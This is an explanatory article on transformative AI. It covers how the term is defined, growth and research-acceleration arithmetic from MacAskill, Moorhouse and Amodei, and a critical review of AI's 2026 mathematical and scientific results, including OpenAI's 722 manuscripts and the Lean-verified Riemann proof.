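# What transformative AI is projected to do: faster science, explosive growth, military dominance and mass surveillance

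## What counts as transformative AI, and which outcomes belong to it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term refers to the system's effects and leaves open how it would work, how closely it would resemble a human mind, and when anyone might build it. Forecasters, economists and policy writers associate it with several predictions: much faster science, economic growth at many times today's rate, industry that builds more of itself, military dominance for whoever leads in AI, surveillance so cheap that a government can watch everyone, and power in the hands of very few people.

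Faster medical research and cheap mass surveillance would probably come from different systems, and would show up in different statistics. Both count as outcomes of transformative AI because of how the term was originally defined.

### The two definitions

That definition comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Its staff wanted to know which future developments, even unlikely ones, could affect the most people most deeply. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the organisation, gives a short definition and a detailed one. The short one covers any AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

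Karnofsky thought this left a great deal to the reader's judgement, so he added a list. AI is transformative under the detailed definition if it fits one or more of these descriptions:

- **Science:** systems capable of doing everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing another technology, where that technology ends up with most of the credit for a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
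- **Jobs:** systems capable of performing, unaided and for about what it costs to employ people, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or behind more than half of the world's wages.
- **AI-centred technology:** surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its core that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

"Unaided" here refers to what the systems could do on their own. Karnofsky thought human scientists might well keep working alongside them, and that the mixed teams might be faster. The jobs condition is tied to jobs as of 2016, so if AI takes over one of them and people move on to other work, the old job still counts.

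The science and jobs conditions in the detailed definition depend largely on what a system is able to do, while the short definition depends on what actually happens. A system able to do most jobs would not change much if laws or habits kept it out of workplaces. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one too. He wanted the longer list so that a person could judge, at a given date, whether transformative AI had arrived.

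These outcomes belong together because the definition requires AI to meet only "one or more" of its conditions. Faster science falls under the science condition. A break from past economic growth rates and industry that builds itself follow most naturally from machines that can do most jobs. Military dominance and mass surveillance fall under the condition on AI-centred technology. Concentrated power has no condition of its own, but several of the conditions could lead to it, for instance if a ruler no longer needed many workers or soldiers.

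A definition that any of several outcomes would satisfy is more likely to be met than any one of those outcomes is to happen. Suppose, for illustration, that there were three independent routes to transformative AI, each with a 10% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and the chance that all three do would be 0.1%. The real routes are surely not independent, which would change the figures. Karnofsky said his forecast relied on there being many possible paths, some of which would not require replicating most of what a human brain does. So a person can be fairly confident that transformative AI is coming and still doubt any particular outcome on the list.

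### How large a change

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it. They tended to underestimate the scale of change it describes. He partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six historical measures: life expectancy at birth, GDP per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity, and the share of people living in a democracy.

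The numbers come from a longer study, Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*. Before industrialisation, average life expectancy worldwide may have changed by about 5 years over nearly three millennia. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. World GDP per person, in 1990 international dollars, stayed between roughly 90 and 200 until 1800, then reached 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900 and 6,539 in 2000. Fewer than 1% of people lived in a democracy in 1800. War-making capacity is an odd measure of well-being, but Muehlhauser uses it as a stand-in for technological power in general, reasoning that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods.

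All six curves bend sharply soon after 1800, and nothing else in recorded history changed them comparably. The Black Death killed perhaps 9.7% of the world's population but did not permanently change the long-run trend.

This evidence is rough. The early life-expectancy figures are a smooth line through historians' guesses, and the energy and military series cover only the leading regions of East and West. Muehlhauser found no long-run data on happiness or the quality of people's social lives. He also assumes that the industrial revolution caused the bend, though he admits this could be wrong. The agricultural revolution mostly happened before written records, so in practice the industrial revolution is the only one available for comparison. Still, the gap between 5 years and 36 is so wide that it would remain even if the figures were off by a lot.

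Britain industrialised from roughly 1760 to 1830, but the global curves in the chart turned between about 1800 and 1880, and most of the gains came later still. A person living through the start of such a transition might see little sign of it in the statistics. Muehlhauser allows for this delay in the 2019 note. He writes that Open Philanthropy was claiming a decent chance that an impact of this size would be more or less locked in within its forecasting period, which is weaker than claiming that it would already have happened.

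### Growth rates and doubling times

Many predictions about transformative AI are annual growth rates, which are easy to misread because growth compounds. A quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. For small rates, dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answer.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 10 years (start = 1) | Time to grow 22-fold |
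|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 | 156 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 | 32 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | 12 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 | 4.5 years |

The last column is there because world GDP per person grew about 22-fold between 1850 and 2000, on the estimates Muehlhauser used, an average of only about 2.1% a year. An economy growing at 30% a year would grow 22-fold in 12 years. Some writers call a lasting move from the lower rate to the higher one a growth regime change.

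Economists often define transformative AI directly by its effect on growth. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek write that AI may be transformative in the sense that it breaks one or both of two long-standing regularities in industrialised countries: stable growth in output per person and a stable labour share (the part of national income that goes to workers). By that definition, AI could be transformative even if growth stayed at 2%, provided wages fell to a very small share of national income. This test differs from Karnofsky's and is in some cases easier to meet. Forecasters also disagree about whether the growth will come. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade. They range from 0.1% to 30%, or from the first row of the table to beyond the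 third.

### What "comparable" leaves open

Even with Muehlhauser's chart, "comparable to the industrial revolution" is vague about how much must change and in how many parts of life. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) criticizes Karnofsky and several later writers for this vagueness. One of the later writers defined transformative AI by "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without saying what would count as radical.

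To remedy this, they first require that the change be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources it had. Changes that meet this requirement can differ in breadth (how many areas of life they reach) and in extremity (how large they are for their time). They then define three levels. "Narrowly transformative AI" could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative AI" could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did, and a general rise in productivity would be one sign of it. "Radically transformative AI" could do all that and also shift the basic measures of human progress as sharply as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

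Karnofsky uses "transformative" for changes at Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's top level, while they use the word for much smaller changes. Two people can therefore agree that AI will be transformative but have in mind changes that differ by an order of magnitude.

The scheme defines the breadth of a change more clearly than its size, since the top level still depends on someone's judgement of which shifts in the measures are radical. It also shows a difficulty with comparing AI to the industrial revolution, because no single technology is widely credited with a change that large. The industrial revolution seems to have needed a cluster of inventions and perhaps favourable social conditions too. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply that AI may be better understood as a method that yields a cluster of technologies, such as language systems and robots.

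### AGI and superintelligence

Two related terms describe what an AI can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, is an intellect far better than humans in virtually every domain that matters. Karnofsky thinks either would probably bring about transformative AI, mainly by meeting the jobs condition.

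An AI could be transformative without human-like generality. If it could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments, it could speed up technology enormously and still be useless at most other work. Karnofsky wanted the looser term because such a system would carry its own risks and benefits, and a definition based on human-like generality would exclude it.

AGI and transformative AI also differ in who can decide whether a model qualifies. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI described its GPT-6 Astra model as the beginning of the "AGI era". A developer can make a claim like that on launch day, and critics can respond by testing the model, but nobody can settle that day whether the model has set off a change like the industrial revolution.

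### Three test cases

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put electricity at their middle level. It altered almost every part of life, and losing it now would very likely kill a great many people, but it did not by itself change the nature of civilisation as farming had. An AI with the same impact as electricity would therefore fall short of Karnofsky's standard.

This verdict depends on how we assign credit for growth. Most of the 22-fold rise in income came after 1900, while electricity was spreading, but Muehlhauser, like Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, credits the whole rise to the industrial revolution that began it. Electricity gets little separate credit because it helped to continue an existing trend. An AI that helped to continue growth over the next century could likewise be indispensable and still not count as transformative.

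An AI that cured most cancers while GDP kept growing at 2% a year would not be transformative because of the cure alone. Muehlhauser considers a cure for all cancers and cites an estimate that it would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, and less on average elsewhere. That would be a huge benefit to many people, but it is about a thirteenth of the 36-year gain that followed industrialisation.

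Neither of Karnofsky's definitions mentions GDP, so the 2% growth isn't what disqualifies the cancer-curing AI. An AI that somehow added 36 years to everyone's life would have a strong claim to be transformative even if the economy carried on as before. How the AI found the cure matters more. If it did all the work of cancer researchers without help, it could probably do much the same in other fields, and the cure would then be early evidence that the AI meets the science condition.

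An AI that only made surveillance nearly free would be the hardest case to classify. It would be far from AGI and might not change economic output. Karnofsky lists a leap in surveillance, through cheaper interpretation of large amounts of data, as a possible example of transformative AI, but says that whether it counted would depend on what happened as a result. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone classify widespread AI surveillance as narrowly transformative, though they concede that its effects would reach much further if it led to robust authoritarian rule.

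Whether cheap mass surveillance counts as transformative seems to depend on politics. If most governments declined to use it, or courts restrained it, it would amount to a change in policing. But if it made dictatorships impossible to remove across much of the world, it could lower the share of people living in democracies, which is one of Muehlhauser's six measures, and perhaps other measures too. Muehlhauser says that global authoritarian rule could be a transformative change for the worse even without a vast death toll.

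### What AI can do in late 2026

As of November 2026, AI systems can do long, difficult work when a computer can check the result, but they are less dependable when the work calls for judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation non-profit METR, finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. Yet when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic says that its Claude Fable 5.2 model ran more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead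 of IPO*. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis right on all five attempts, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A Google DeepMind system sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real office tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. METR found models at Anthropic improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, but human researchers there remain in control of the work, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

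## Faster science: the argument for a century of progress in a decade

Several of the projected effects of transformative AI depend on faster research. If AI could do the thinking that scientists and engineers do, new technology would probably arrive sooner, and medicine, weapons and economic growth would change with it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a technology explosion, a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress. They think it more likely than not that, in a decade starting soon after AI matches human researchers, the world would make at least as much progress as it would otherwise make in a century.

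### The last century in ten years

To convey the scale, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. In this version of history, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the 13-day standoff of 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a much riskier course.

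The 31-hour figure is only an illustration. Faster research would not make ships cross the Atlantic ten times faster, and if every process did speed up equally, the same history would play out sooner. The problem is that people would not speed up, so MacAskill and Moorhouse offer another version, in which technology changes as much as it did between 1925 and 2025 but everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day.

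On that version, much of the lost time is time between crises, when governments learn what a new technology does and agree on rules for it. They spend some of that time deliberating, which good AI advisers might shorten, and some following procedures such as public notice periods, which a legislature could shorten but an adviser couldn't. In 2020 the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' public notice.

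### The argument in steps

MacAskill and Moorhouse's case for the speed-up runs roughly as follows:

1. Human research effort grows slowly, by less than 5% a year worldwide.
2. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year.
3. AI research effort will reach parity with human research effort, probably within two decades.
4. More research effort produces more technological progress, even after diminishing returns.
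5. So once AI reaches parity, total research effort will grow far faster than it does now, and technological progress will speed up greatly.

"AI research effort" means the research-relevant thinking done by all running AI systems, measured as the number of human researchers who would contribute as much. When it equals human research effort, AI adds as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. Before then, even 25-fold growth in AI research effort barely changes the combined total, because AI's share is so small.

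The figure of 25 comes from multiplying two trends. Running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. For the price trend, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a model from late 2022, which cost $20 per million tokens (fragments of words), with one from less than three years later that cost $0.04, a 500-fold fall, and scored better on a general-knowledge test. But that test doesn't show that the later model would be as good at research, so useful research effort could grow more slowly than 25-fold a year. It could also grow faster, since developers can use the gains for smarter models instead of more copies.

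Some of the evidence behind premises 2 and 3 has changed since 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that the length of machine-learning tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put it at 4.2 months on METR's stricter measure, which requires an 80% success rate. Both estimates make early parity more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse, however, became a little more cautious. In a later edit of the web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they added that returns to larger training runs may be diminishing and changed one statement about parity from "within the coming years" to "within the coming decade or two", but kept the 25-fold figure.

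### How research effort becomes progress

Premise 4 needs a rule for how much progress a given amount of effort buys. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation from growth economics called the idea production function:

growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, which economists usually measure by total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment). *S* is research effort, and α is a constant that fits the equation to the data. The exponents λ and β represent two kinds of diminishing returns.

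λ is there because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.75, the value MacAskill and Moorhouse adopt, a hundred times the effort gives only about 32 times the progress.

β is there because the easy ideas run out. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, give Moore's Law as an example. Keeping up the famous doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and they found the same pattern everywhere they looked. From their work MacAskill and Moorhouse take β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole. This is a steep penalty. Each time the level of technology doubles, it takes about nine times the research effort to keep progress going at the same rate.

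With these values, research effort that grows 4% a year improves technology by 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year, which MacAskill and Moorhouse treat as the normal pace. A century of progress in a decade means ten times that pace for ten years. Effort would have to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, to reach the faster pace immediately. It would then have to grow by 40% a year to maintain that pace as ideas got harder to find, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. Together, these increases multiply effort by 21.5 × 29, or about 620, which is the basis for their figure of "600 or more".

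The actual requirement is somewhat higher, because no real workforce grows 21-fold all at once. If effort grows steadily from its starting level, the equation gives a required growth rate of about 120% a year, or 2,700-fold over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the rate nearer 100% and later round the total to 1,000-fold.

The difference hardly matters next to the growth they forecast. In their conservative case, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing by the time AI reaches parity, and AI does not accelerate its own improvement. Effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over ten years, because each year efficiency rises 2.5-fold and the computing power for running models doubles. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years of progress in the decade. Solving the same equation in continuous time gives about 280.

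The paper gives two inconsistent figures for this conservative rise. A table puts it at 10^7, or ten million-fold, but a few pages later the text has "ten billion-fold", a thousand times more. The web version has the same mismatch. Ten million is the correct figure under the stated assumptions, since fivefold growth a year for ten years comes to about that much. It is still a thousand times the 10,000-fold rise that MacAskill and Moorhouse finally settle on as sufficient.

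### Experiments, equipment and waiting

The calculation so far counts only the thinking involved in research. Researchers also need physical labor, instruments and time, and an AI that thinks ten million times as much can't make cells divide any faster. This is an objection to premise 4. More research effort did produce more progress in the past, but the added researchers usually had laboratories, while growth in AI effort would add only thinking.

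MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. In a note, they give thinking a weight of 0.7 in research effort and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, because labour accounts for around 70% of research spending. If physical inputs do not grow at all, the 620-fold requirement rises to roughly 7,400-fold, which is still within their allowance of 10,000.

However, they combine the two inputs using the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. That seems doubtful at the extremes, since a thousandth scientist may add nothing in a laboratory with one microscope.

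Another note uses a more pessimistic rule, prompted by the economist Philip Trammell. Suppose researchers first do the work that can be done in parallel, and then mostly wait for experiments that have to happen one after another. Progress might then rise only with the logarithm of effort, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. A ten million-fold rise in effort would take technological growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%. This is just above the tenfold mark, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case is no longer clear, especially as the calculation leaves out ideas getting harder to find.

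They could also have conceded that the ten years as a whole contain less than a century of progress, since growth reaches 19.6% only at the end of the decade. The table shows the solution to each version of the equation for the full decade after parity.

| Assumption | Progress in ten years, in years at the normal pace |
|---|---|
| Effort grows 4% a year | 10 |
| Effort doubles every year | about 80 |
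| Effort grows fivefold a year, and only thinking matters | about 280 |
| Fivefold, with physical inputs fixed (Cobb-Douglas) | about 170 |
| Fivefold, with logarithmic returns | about 70 |
| Fivefold, with logarithmic returns and ideas getting harder to find | about 40 |

Even the fourfold acceleration in the last row would be extraordinary. But the same fivefold growth in effort can yield 280 years of progress or 40, depending on how returns change when effort becomes enormous, and there is little historical evidence about that. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that the effective number of researchers rose roughly 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, whereas the conservative case has effort rising ten million-fold in ten years.

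AI researchers may also duplicate each other's work less than human researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention research suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication among humans is really a decline in average ability as more people enter research. Adding copies of a good model would not lower average ability, so λ could be closer to 1. But models that share training data may share blind spots. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a system that searched for new concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds it was still finding connections, but new concepts no longer took it further from where it began. DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggests using several different models on one problem to preserve competing ideas.

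### Amodei's "compressed 21st century"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar forecast for biology and medicine in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that powerful AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in those fields within 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He defined powerful AI as millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and can direct laboratory work. He listed eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years among the likely results. He admits that he used no rigorous method, and his company sells AI.

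Amodei argues from how biology has advanced rather than from a growth equation. In his view, major discoveries, often broad tools such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR, come perhaps once a year and drive more than half of all progress. A small number of people make them, often repeatedly, which suggests that talent is scarcer than laboratory time. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, yet it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes in general. This is decent evidence that good ideas sometimes go unnoticed for decades, but weaker evidence that a cleverer scientist would have had the idea in 1990, because a discovery that looks overdue in hindsight may still have depended on later data and tools.

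Amodei also lists what would limit a very intelligent AI:

- **The speed of the outside world:** cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data:** particle physicists already have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- **Complexity:** nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
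- **Human constraints:** these include trial regulations, people's habits and the behaviour of governments.
- **Physical laws.**

He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, such as cell cultures that replace animal experiments. But they are still why he forecasts a tenfold acceleration and not a hundredfold one. He is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, since too many experiments would have to work the first time. Oddly, he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is also at least a hundredfold acceleration.

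*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches Amodei's figure differently, using Amdahl's Law, a rule from computing about how much a job can be sped up when part of it stays slow. If 90% of scientific work is routine and AI makes that part *s* times faster, while the other 10% is insight that has to happen in sequence, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/*s*). This would reach its limit of ten only if routine work took no time. If AI made routine work ten times faster, which the paper describes as plausible, science overall would go only 5.3 times faster, and a century of progress would take 19 years.

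The agreement with Amodei is also partly a coincidence. He thinks AI will speed up insight and experiments will limit progress, whereas in the Amdahl calculation AI speeds up experiments and insight limits progress. The 90/10 split is also only an assumption.

### Mathematics, medicine and the fields between them

MacAskill and Moorhouse's first reply to the objection about experiments is that overall progress is an average across fields, so it isn't limited to the pace of the slowest ones. Even with no progress at all in medicine or particle physics, they argue, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could add up to a century's worth. The arithmetic may be right, but it makes the conclusion much less interesting. Most people wouldn't picture a century of progress with no new medicine, and it might do little for life expectancy, one of the measures Muehlhauser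 used to show the scale of the industrial revolution. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that a field can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes very productive, so averaging progress across fields doesn't directly give growth in total factor productivity.

They also argue that abundant thinking would make experiments far more useful. AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of research into designing an experiment and analysing its results, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. The rewards would attract more investment in laboratories, where people and later robots would run many more experiments in parallel. AI researchers could also be experts in many fields at once, or study a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes. How much this helps a given field depends on what slows that field down.

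Mathematics involves almost no slow physical work, so an AI can propose a proof, check it and try again entirely on a computer. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced from about 4,000 open problems. DeBardeleben observes that the limiting work is now checking, correcting and absorbing such results. Software can do some of the checking when a proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, but the proofs not yet in Lean may contain errors. Premise 4 holds nearly as stated in mathematics, and a century of theorems in a decade seems plausible, though it is unclear how much technology those theorems would lead to.

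Computer science is close to mathematics, except that many experiments need a lot of computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data on four leading firms to estimate how easily extra thinking can replace computing power in AI research. One estimate implies that it can do so readily, and the other that it hardly can at all. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold AI research back.

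Simulation can replace some laboratory work in protein research and materials science, so these fields could plausibly speed up a great deal, but unevenly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, did in one. They also say that a predicted structure leaves out details that matter for designing drugs. DeBardeleben says researchers can trust a simulation only where measurements have already confirmed it, so more simulation makes good measurements more valuable. He expects automated laboratories to help most where samples and procedures are standard, and least where research depends on unique observations or very large facilities.

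Particle physics is harder to speed up. AI could design a better accelerator and perhaps help build it sooner, but physicists would still have to run it to collect the data.

Testing on patients is often the slow step in drug development. Amodei argues that trials take so long mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Drugs with large effects get through faster, and he cites the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could also help by screening health records to match patients to trials, and by rejecting drugs that are likely to fail before anyone tests them on people.

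These savings are real, but researchers still have to wait for the disease to develop. A large effect reduces the number of patients a trial needs more than it shortens the trial. COVID was a favourable case because people caught it and fell ill within weeks. To find out whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease, researchers have to wait to see who gets it. In a decade they can learn from ten successive rounds of one-year trials but only two rounds of five-year trials, however many drugs they test in parallel.

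Amodei's forecast therefore looks most plausible for laboratory discoveries and for treatments with large, quick effects. For medicine as a whole, a speed-up of several times is easier to defend than a tenfold one. Ageing is the hardest case because it takes decades. Amodei hopes for a reliable biological marker of ageing, which would let researchers judge a treatment without waiting for people to grow old. But researchers would first have to follow a group of people for many years to confirm that the marker predicts how long they live.

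## What AI has measurably done for research so far

MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast a century of progress in a decade once AI does as much research as people do. AI does not yet do that much, but it has already proved theorems, written research code and designed drugs, and its record gives some idea of how much progress extra AI effort produces.

The record is easy to misread because "research" covers several things that can change separately. A discovery is a single new result, such as a proof. A scientist's output is the number of papers, patents or programs she produces in a year. A field's rate of progress is how quickly its researchers collectively come to know or do more. Useful technology is what people outside the laboratory adopt. Researchers in a field could publish twice as many papers without learning more than before, and a drug company could find ten promising molecules and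 sell none of them.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Most of the well-checked AI discoveries are in mathematics. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026 cover 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions in 63% of these groups, or about 234, and special cases in another 27%.

One striking result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians knew only that the real parts of these zeros lay between 0 and 1, excluding a narrowing region at each edge. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry means that none has a real part below 1/8. The proof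 came with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and outsiders have rerun the check.

Only about 42% of the release's main results came with a Lean proof, though Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more. Those 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the 722 released, but more may need changes, since nobody could have read the rest so quickly. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

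Some manuscripts depend on others, so errors can spread. The model's answer to a famous question, whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed either result at the time.

Mathematicians who opened the files gave mixed assessments. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would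 probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him.

### What a computer check establishes

A Lean check shows that a proof establishes the exact statement written in the file. A person still has to confirm that this statement matches the intended problem and that the accompanying paper describes the same argument.

In September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but by a different route from the paper's.

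Part of another prize problem is to prove that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists as consistent mathematics. OpenAI said it had proved this. Woit (2026), in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, replies that the official problem description explicitly excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. If he is right, the prize question could remain open even if the code is flawless.

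The best-verified discovery so far is a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof the next day. The proof surpassed OpenAI's 7/8 result for the zeta function, which was about six weeks old.

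### Novelty and credit

A correct AI result may not be new. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the problem list, had missed. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten further results on problems that it said had seen no progress for at least a decade. These were real advances, unlike those of 2025, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

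In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen then told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). To measure a speed-up, we would need to know when the group would have made the discovery without Claude. If it would have needed only a few more months, the speed-up was small, even though the discovery is genuine.

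In Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof, he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics and found a substitute for the one technique that does not carry over to whole numbers. Claude worked out how far the substitute had to go, and Alpöge writes that it "far outpaced" him near the end, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Claude's contribution was large, but the work also needed an expert who knew which old proof to imitate.

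### How often the models fail

OpenAI's list of successes doesn't establish how often its model succeeds. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems, so 372 groups of results would be a success rate of about 9%. That figure is unreliable because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, which would exclude problems the model solved but the company found dull. Sutherland wants the company to release the failures too. Several mathematicians suspect that the model wrote some of the questions itself, which would make the rate even harder to interpret.

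In a cleaner test by Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 of the 652 Erdős problems that were still open. Bloom chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult, and a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

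Epoch also let Astra try again with larger budgets. It solved three more problems, for five in all, while 172 attempts at the others failed. The successes cost between $47 and $1,384 each, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). But all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's statement that its average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If that average leaves out failed attempts, and a failed attempt uses about as much compute as a successful one, the true figure per result is nearly eleven times higher. That much compute would still cost little compared with a mathematician's salary.

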